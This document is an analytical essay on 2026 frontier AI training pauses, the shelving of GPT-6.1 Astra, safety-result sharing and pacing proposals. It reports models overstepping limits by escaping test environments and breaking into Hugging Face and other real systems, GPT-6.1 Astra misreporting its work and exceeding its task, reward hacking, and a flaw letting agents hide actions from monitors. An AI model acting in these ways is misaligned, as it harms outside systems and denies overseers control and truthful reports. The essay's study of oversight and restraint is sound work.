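In November OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted security customers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, the company's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, had begun to release fixes. Withholding the model from everyone would have delayed those repairs, and restricted access provided some of the benefit without a public launch.

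The closest parallel to the earlier cases is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. About seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its instructions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that OpenAI scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, so a new safeguard seems to have helped restart training as well.

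Bloomberg also notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Either would give OpenAI a reason to want a new flagship that week, but neither shows that OpenAI moved the date. Shelving one model had not stopped OpenAI from selling others in the same series. OpenAI's release list includes the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, which the company described as having "near-Astra intelligence", and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

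PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* draws a more alarming conclusion from the November releases. It reports that GPT-6.2 has the cyber capabilities that OpenAI had limited to approved security teams two weeks earlier, and warns banks to assume that attackers now have the same tools as defenders. If so, the restriction gave defenders little more than a two-week head start. But a model can have an ability and still refuse to use it for most customers, as the comparison between Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 shows. How much protection the public lost depends on how often GPT-6.2 refuses requests that GPT-6 Cyber accepts, and on how easily a determined attacker can get around those refusals.

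## When have safety findings slowed developers down?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after learning that it was more dangerous than they had thought. OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic suspended some tests and some training. These decisions are the strongest evidence against the idea that safety research mainly speeds companies up.

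Developers had written policies for such decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable mitigations are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High capabilities before releasing it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group recommends which safeguards to require, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, so the effect of a finding still depends on them.

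### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

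OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and successful behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. That evidence was a research finding, but OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might reach this level until 7 August, when the attack had already led it to stop some work.

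OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Some of the slowdown continued after the pause. OpenAI now monitors its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and it estimated that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them. With a fixed amount of computing power, it can do only 83 per cent (1 ÷ 1.2) as much of this work as before. Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping the work for two months. A permanent safeguard may therefore slow a company's research more than a two-week pause, although the overhead varies a lot between jobs and OpenAI can buy more computers.

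OpenAI had missed an earlier warning at the start of July, when the agents' activity caused an outage in one of its internal services. OpenAI later reported that its security team had fixed the weaknesses it found and that the company had resumed its cybersecurity tests. The attack on Hugging Face came later that month. This is a small example of Wei Dai's worry, because OpenAI repaired the fault it could see and carried on before it understood how its agents were behaving.

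### What Anthropic stopped

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August.

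Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused outside partners' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic also stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks with rules for scoring them. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the pause in testing was fairly minor, while the pause in training was probably much more expensive but seemed smaller than OpenAI's.

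New safeguards allowed the work to restart. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action and alerts a person. It also asked outside partners to commit to stricter isolation and monitoring. By 31 August all the cybersecurity tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

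Anthropic also slowed some of its work earlier in the year, before it knew of any incident. In February, while training Mythos Preview, it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from the earlier version. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, because staff were producing them faster than the company could check them. Anthropic found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments and withdrew those until it fixed them.

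The same month, Anthropic decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-equipped attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

Anthropic later tested the effects of flawed training environments by training a model on 80 real ones that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. This supports Anthropic's view that its work in the spring prevented worse incidents. But the experiment concentrated flawed environments in the model's training, so the results probably exaggerate what would have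 happened without the freeze.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model gained only limited internet access, and OpenAI said it had contained the incident. The company still paused reinforcement learning on its most capable models and stopped running them internally.

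OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, barred the systems from internet access and improved its means of shutting agents down. It resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The exercise also provided some of the evidence for restarting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

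On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

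### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deception than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

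GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at sticking with hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within its authority and telling users clearly what it had done.

This is the clearest case from 2026 of a risk finding leading a developer to cancel a release. Still, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since many customers would reject an assistant that misreports its work. It was under political pressure too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, and that Florida's attorney general wanted a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The same test results might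 have had less influence on the decision without that pressure.

The finding stopped one model but not the product line. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day at its developer conference, and having another new model to sell probably made Astra easier to give up. It also kept the shelved model's base for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The original launch was due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra than OpenAI had planned.

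### Accidents and test results

The table separates decisions that an incident prompted from those that companies based on research findings.

| Decision | What prompted it | Did an incident prompt it? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undoes part of a training run (February) | Signs of reward hacking | No | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments (April) | More faulty environments than it could check | No | About a month |
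| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (summer) | The Hugging Face attack, then Astra's test results | Yes | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic pauses tests and riskier training (summer) | Incidents during cybersecurity tests | Yes | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use (September) | A model's escape from its training environment | Yes | 11 days |
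| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Tests of deception and obedience to limits | No, but it came after the July and September incidents | Permanent for that version |

The training pauses that affected the most work all came after incidents. At Anthropic, research findings led to a short rollback and a freeze on changes to environments before the company knew of any incident. Test results led OpenAI to slow GPT-6 Astra in August and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it made both decisions after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested the August slowdown could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity, though Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April.

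However, an accident affects a company's decisions only if somebody notices it and works out what happened. Anthropic found its three incidents because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Without that search, it would have had no reason to pause, even though the models had already broken into real systems.

### Did rivals slow down too?

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some of their work. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to look for similar problems, so a published risk finding slowed a rival. The opposite happened in the hypothetical case, where one company's filter led another to cut its tests short. But Anthropic paused because its own models had misbehaved, so its pause doesn't show that it would slow down merely to match a competitor's caution.

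Anthropic kept launching products in September while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic must have prepared the launch well in advance, so the date isn't evidence that it hurried to take advantage of OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI's competitors did move ahead that autumn. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The original Astra scored about 57 on that index, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Fable 5.2 at 65. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, so a single release moved OpenAI past Google and closed most of the gap with Anthropic. A delay of several weeks is a much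 smaller sacrifice than the year or more that a harder safety problem might require.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so competitors also found out late. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can often hold back together only if each learns quickly enough what the other is doing. A rival that had promised to pause training for as long as OpenAI did would have kept waiting for 22 days after OpenAI resumed. If it had expected such a delay, it might not have agreed to pause.

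By December 2026, OpenAI had ended both of its training pauses and released a successor to the shelved model. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception, one of the faults that had led OpenAI to shelve the earlier version. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system of isolated research environments, alignment tests and monitoring that continues after release. Anthropic had resumed most of its paused work by the end of August. In this period, developers who showed restraint paused for days or weeks and then continued under stricter rules.

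### Do mitigations speed release and risk findings slow it?

In the 2026 pauses, risk findings stopped work and mitigations allowed it to restart. But mitigations can also slow a company down, and risk findings do not always do so. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, is a mitigation that slows further research because it uses computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, and it released the model anyway.

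A company may also act on a risk finding because it expects to have a mitigation soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had a good idea of how to isolate and monitor their models better, and most of the paused work resumed within weeks. If nobody had known how to do this, they might have waited for years or decided that the risk was acceptable. In February, Anthropic had dropped its binding promise to pause, partly because it feared having to stop alone while others continued. Research on mitigations can therefore make companies more willing to act on risk findings, because it shortens the pause they expect.

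Evaluations fit the rule least well, because nobody knows in advance whether the model will pass. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous fault. A test finds the fault 60 per cent of the time if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. The test has an 18 per cent chance of raising the alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is faulty falls to

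0.12 ÷ 0.82 = 14.6 per cent.

A company that accepts a risk of up to 40 per cent would have released the model without the test, so the test can only slow it down. The chance that it releases a faulty model falls from 30 to 12 per cent. A company that accepts no more than 20 per cent would have held the model back, so the same test can only speed it up, and that chance rises from zero to 12 per cent.

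A release gate puts a company in the second position, because it can't release the model until somebody shows that the model meets the conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a similar gate for training, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Every test a model passed would then be a reason to continue. Such a gate is still safer than releasing or training models without any test. In the example, the cautious company with the test has a 12 per cent risk of releasing a faulty model, compared with 30 per cent for the bolder company without it.

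The Hugging Face attack first led OpenAI to stop work, but a test its researchers later based on the attack became a reason to proceed. The simulated test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When OpenAI released Astra, it cited the result as evidence that Astra was its most aligned model so far. But a good result for one model doesn't show that the next will behave as well. Another OpenAI model escaped from its training environment 17 days after Astra's launch began, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor.

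A model can also pass a test and still have the fault the test was meant to find. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in the summer's incidents, and it has since added tests for that behaviour. In the numerical example, a company that wrongly believed the test caught 90 per cent of faults would estimate the remaining risk at 4 per cent when it was actually 15 per cent. It might then release a model it would otherwise have held back.

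Findings that reveal a technology's power as well as its danger can make rivals hurry. In Stafford and colleagues' model of a race between two evenly matched states with low enmity, where losing was 30 per cent as bad as a disaster, the states used the weaker version of a technology only if its risk of disaster was below 7.5 per cent. If researchers find that this risk is 8 per cent instead of 5, both states wait. But if the same finding also convinces them that losing would be 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the limit rises to 10 per cent and they go ahead. News that a model can break into well-protected systems could plausibly raise both the states' estimate of the risk and their estimate of how bad losing would be.

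Little public evidence from 2026 supports the fear that safety warnings make rivals speed up. OpenAI's disclosure made Anthropic more careful, and when the US government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, its response took the model off the market for 19 days. But a company has little reason to announce that a warning made it speed up, and a government has even less reason to reveal that a warning led it to expand a secret cyber programme. The lack of known examples is therefore only weak evidence that warnings don't have this effect.

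## Should safety results be shared, withheld or tied to conditions?

Before the company in the hypothetical case puts its model on sale, it has to decide what to do with its virus filter. It can give the filter to its rival, keep it secret or show it only to chosen people. It can also set itself further conditions for a launch, or try to get its rival to slow down too. These choices affect different decisions between a safety result and a hurried release.

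| What a company or its researchers can do | Decision they hope to change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share the result, freely or in return for restraint | Whether a rival launches with or without the safeguard | Part of the company's lead |
| Keep the result secret | How fast a rival can move | Rivals may launch without the safeguard, and outsiders can't check the company's claims |
| Choose the audience | What the people who receive the result do with it | Researchers have to predict behaviour that they can't test |
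| Set conditions in advance | When the company itself trains or launches a model | Delay, even for models that turn out to be harmless |
| Slow down jointly | Whether any company needs to hurry | Later benefits, and ground lost to anyone who stays out |

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, analyses a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is central to a similar bargain in which countries get peaceful nuclear technology if they don't build weapons. The pact has to be self-enforcing, meaning that neither side can gain by breaking it. When the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

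An example much cruder than their model suggests why. Suppose winning is worth 100, the shared discoveries are worth 30 to the laggard, and sharing them leaves the leader 10 worse off. A laggard with a 40 per cent chance of winning expects 40 from a race, so it won't accept 30 to stay out. If its chance is 5 per cent, the leader expects to lose 5 in a race and won't give up 10 to prevent it. Both sides gain from the pact when the laggard's chance is between 10 and 30 per cent. If winning is worth 200, that range shrinks to between 5 and 15 per cent. The danger of a disaster, which the example ignores, would give both sides another reason to agree.

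The company with the virus filter could offer a smaller bargain, giving its rival the filter if the rival completes its summer tests. But it can't take the filter back if the rival breaks its word. The company would also need something to offer later, such as regular updates against new attacks.

According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, most scholars and policymakers want some system to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but they disagree about whether the existing one has done more harm than good. Critics object to its policy of sharing peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. AI companies would face a similar problem if the discoveries they shared had technical spillover.

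A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. It has less of this problem because it doesn't make the weapon more powerful. Since an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere threatens everybody, a country seems to have good reason to give such technology even to its enemies. The United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, but it withheld more complex technology in other cases.

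The difference may be how complex the technology is. A government can explain a simple lock on a nuclear weapon in a document or a conversation, but a complex system takes practical knowledge that scientists can pass on only by working closely together. They need enough trust to do this without revealing secrets about the weapons. American scientists managed some exchanges on nuclear security with Russia and China in the 1990s. By analogy, an AI company can publish a training method fairly easily, but may find it harder to share a classifier that depends on records of attacks on its own products.

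Sharing may also work without a bargain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt one another's published safety methods and compete to look responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Amodei has an interest in believing this, but it is consistent with Anthropic's report that rivals introduced classifiers like its own.

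He concedes that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. The blogger believes that even the best safety practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade.

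### What do rivals learn about each other?

Publishing a safety result can also show rivals how advanced a company's models are. If a company describes how it stops a model from breaking into well-protected networks, its rivals learn that it has a model capable of doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart but may cut corners to win when they learn that they are close.

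*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of that paper, builds on a simpler model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, each competitor starts with some capability and gives up part of it for safety. Whoever has the most capability left wins, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster.

Suppose both competitors think losing is as bad as a disaster. A laggard with a capability of 0.4 will give up nothing for safety, so a leader with a capability of 0.9 can choose a safety level of almost 0.5 and still win, which leaves about a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the laggard's capability is 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of only about 0.1 and still win, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90 per cent.

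In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sufficiently hostile competitors are more dangerous when they know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Emery and colleagues trace this result to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. When luck also matters, cutting corners on safety achieves less, and public information is often safer because competitors who don't know where they stand keep taking risks they would avoid if they knew they were far ahead or far behind.

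Their historical example is the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. But better information might not have restrained it, since the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

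The draft also considers disasters caused by the losers' systems. The race is more dangerous when the loser's safety counts for more, because laggards cut more corners and each competitor relies on the others to be careful. This strengthens the case for giving safeguards to companies that are behind. If the leaders are close and a small advantage decides the race, it also favours publishing the safeguard with as little detail as possible about the model it protects.

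### When is secrecy worth the cost?

If a company keeps a safeguard secret, its rivals may launch without it. In the earlier example of a safeguard that halved the risk of each release, sharing it with a rival that was going to launch anyway cut the total risk by a third. Secrecy would have been safer only if sharing led to at least two extra releases. The calculation changes if the safeguard has technical spillover, or if publishing it helps attackers get round it.

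Anthropic cited the danger of spillover when it withheld evidence in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

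Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing the causes of the speed-up might show others how to go faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive. The safety and commercial reasons both supported the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

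When METR had to leave out important evidence, it described that evidence as fully as it could without revealing it. This approach works better for findings about risk than for safeguards, because a government can respond to a finding that AI research is speeding up without knowing the methods behind it, but a rival can't install a filter without knowing how to build it.

### Who should receive a result?

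The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical result is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A model that obeys its user or always answers truthfully can help that user build a dangerous AI system. Tools that show developers how their model works also help them develop the next one faster.

Critch thinks that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use better ways to make models do what people want, both in their products and in their own programming tools. He doesn't conclude that all such research is harmful, or that a faster schedule is always worse. For instance, if AGI arrived after a long delay, it might suddenly be able to use a large stock of computing power built up in the meantime.

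He advises working out who will use a result and how. One reader replied that work which improves safety culture is generally very positive, and gave the example of BadLlama, a demonstration involving Meta's Llama model. Another reader answered that such work does good because it is public. If an unscrupulous company were the only one with the research, it could use it to get round Llama's safeguards.

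This is difficult because people are bad at predicting how others will use a technology. One commenter doubted that anyone has good models of this even for past technologies. Another thought that work on making AI obedient could still be worth doing without such a prediction, if an AI that nobody can control is much more dangerous than one that obeys the wrong people. A third warned that having avoided complicity in harm would be little comfort if AGI arrived without good plans for aligning it.

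A researcher with the virus filter could reduce the guesswork by giving it first to government testers and to rivals that already have dangerous models. A researcher employed by an AI company has less choice, because the employer normally sees the result first and owns it.

### Conditions that a company sets in advance

A company can limit in advance how it will respond to a good safety result. If it writes down in January which tests a model must pass, it will find it harder to decide in June that a weak filter is enough. However, a rule written early may turn out to be badly designed, and a company can easily revise its rules, as Anthropic did shortly before two launches.

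Even an unchanged rule can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a threshold depends on judgement, the company can decide in its own favour, though an outside reviewer with access to private data can at least make the disagreement public.

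Researchers can also limit how far a result persuades people to launch by stating what they didn't test. Suppose a filter lets through 1 per cent of the kinds of attack that its makers tried. If a fifth of real attacks are of another kind, and half of those get through, the overall success rate is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 per cent.

An executive who reads only that a safety filter blocks 99 per cent of attacks may approve a launch. If the report also lists the kinds of attack that researchers did not test, the executive has a reason to wait for more tests. The main objection to relying on such a list is that researchers can include only the gaps they know about.

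A safety case, a method from safety-critical industries, combines such claims into a full argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument for releasing a model with a virus filter doesn't justify releasing the same model without one.

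In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring such arguments before leading training runs continue. This would cover unreleased models, which a condition on public release misses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October 2026, accounted for much of the speed-up METR found. Anthropic could use these models to develop their successors without selling them to anyone.

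Elon Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce the public's exposure without restricting the companies' internal use of those capabilities. Requiring a safety case for training could restrict internal use, but it would interrupt the work on which the companies compete most directly.

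The people who write the argument would usually also want the training to continue, so it matters a lot who judges the argument. A regulator could do this instead of the company. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the company wanted mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules would also apply to competitors, unlike conditions a company sets for itself.

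### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but were not asking for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

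This made the letter easier for companies to support. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But supporting the tools doesn't commit a company to using them. A company that slows down alone may lose ground, a problem Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

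*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for slower progress now. It proposed that each leading company first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check the company's commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

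Amodei thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody in 2023 had a good use for the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Current models can, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a slowdown makes safety results more useful because researchers have time to build on them before the next models arrive.

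Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with the call, according to The Indian Express. Amodei himself opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would have to wait for the benefits. Both objections are also made against slowing down. As an example of the harm waiting can do, he cites his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

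Amodei answers that the United States could slow down moderately without losing its lead, particularly if it keeps its export controls. In his comments on the second essay, thezvi argues that the lead is larger than Amodei assumes. He also wants Amodei to explain why he believes AI can be built safely, how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't, and whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined.

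The companies also have financial reasons to keep going. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability could help them justify raising more money.

### What had the companies done by December 2026?

Anthropic had begun carrying out the first of Amodei's steps. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

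Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators in two lower tiers have less access, and those in the lowest need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was in the lowest tier when it began reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. CNA says that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which makes it harder to be sure they are independent.

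The size of the team is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank inspectors because large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

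Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. This was still a promise in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In December, thezvi welcomed companies letting evaluators in, but wrote that they weren't giving the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

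The later steps had made less progress. The United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but for the industry they were still proposals. thezvi doubted that even the risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to satisfy only the letter of the rules.

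So companies had made more progress on monitoring than on slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, better monitoring can help firms hold back together, but evaluators can't enforce a limit that no company has accepted. According to CNA, the companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down.

### A wider margin or a faster schedule?

AI systems are also starting to do safety research, which could produce safety results much faster. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers that covered ten target failures and included a comparison with 28 human researchers. Such a comparison can help show how much safety work AI could take over, but not how a company will use the time it saves.

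Suppose a new model needs 8 months of capability work and 12 months of safety work. The company does both at the same time and releases the model when both are finished. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the speed of one or both.

| What AI speeds up | Capability work finished | Safety work finished | Release | Spare time for more safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
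| Safety work only | Month 8 | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Both | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |

If AI speeds up only the safety work, the company releases the model four months earlier and still has two months for extra checks. If AI speeds up both, the company releases six months earlier and adds no extra checks. If it kept to the original date in either case, it would have six spare months, enough to do safety work that would have taken a year without AI.

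METR's findings suggest that capability work is already speeding up. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of benchmark scores about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop it. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the company's overall progress sped up far less.

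Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was carrying out this assessment. Faster safety research might therefore only keep up with faster capability research. To get a wider margin, a company could promise in advance to put half of any time saved into further safety work. In the example, doubling the speed of safety work saves six months, so the company would do three months of extra safety work and release the model in month 9, whether or not capability work had also sped up. Embedded evaluators could check whether it kept the promise.
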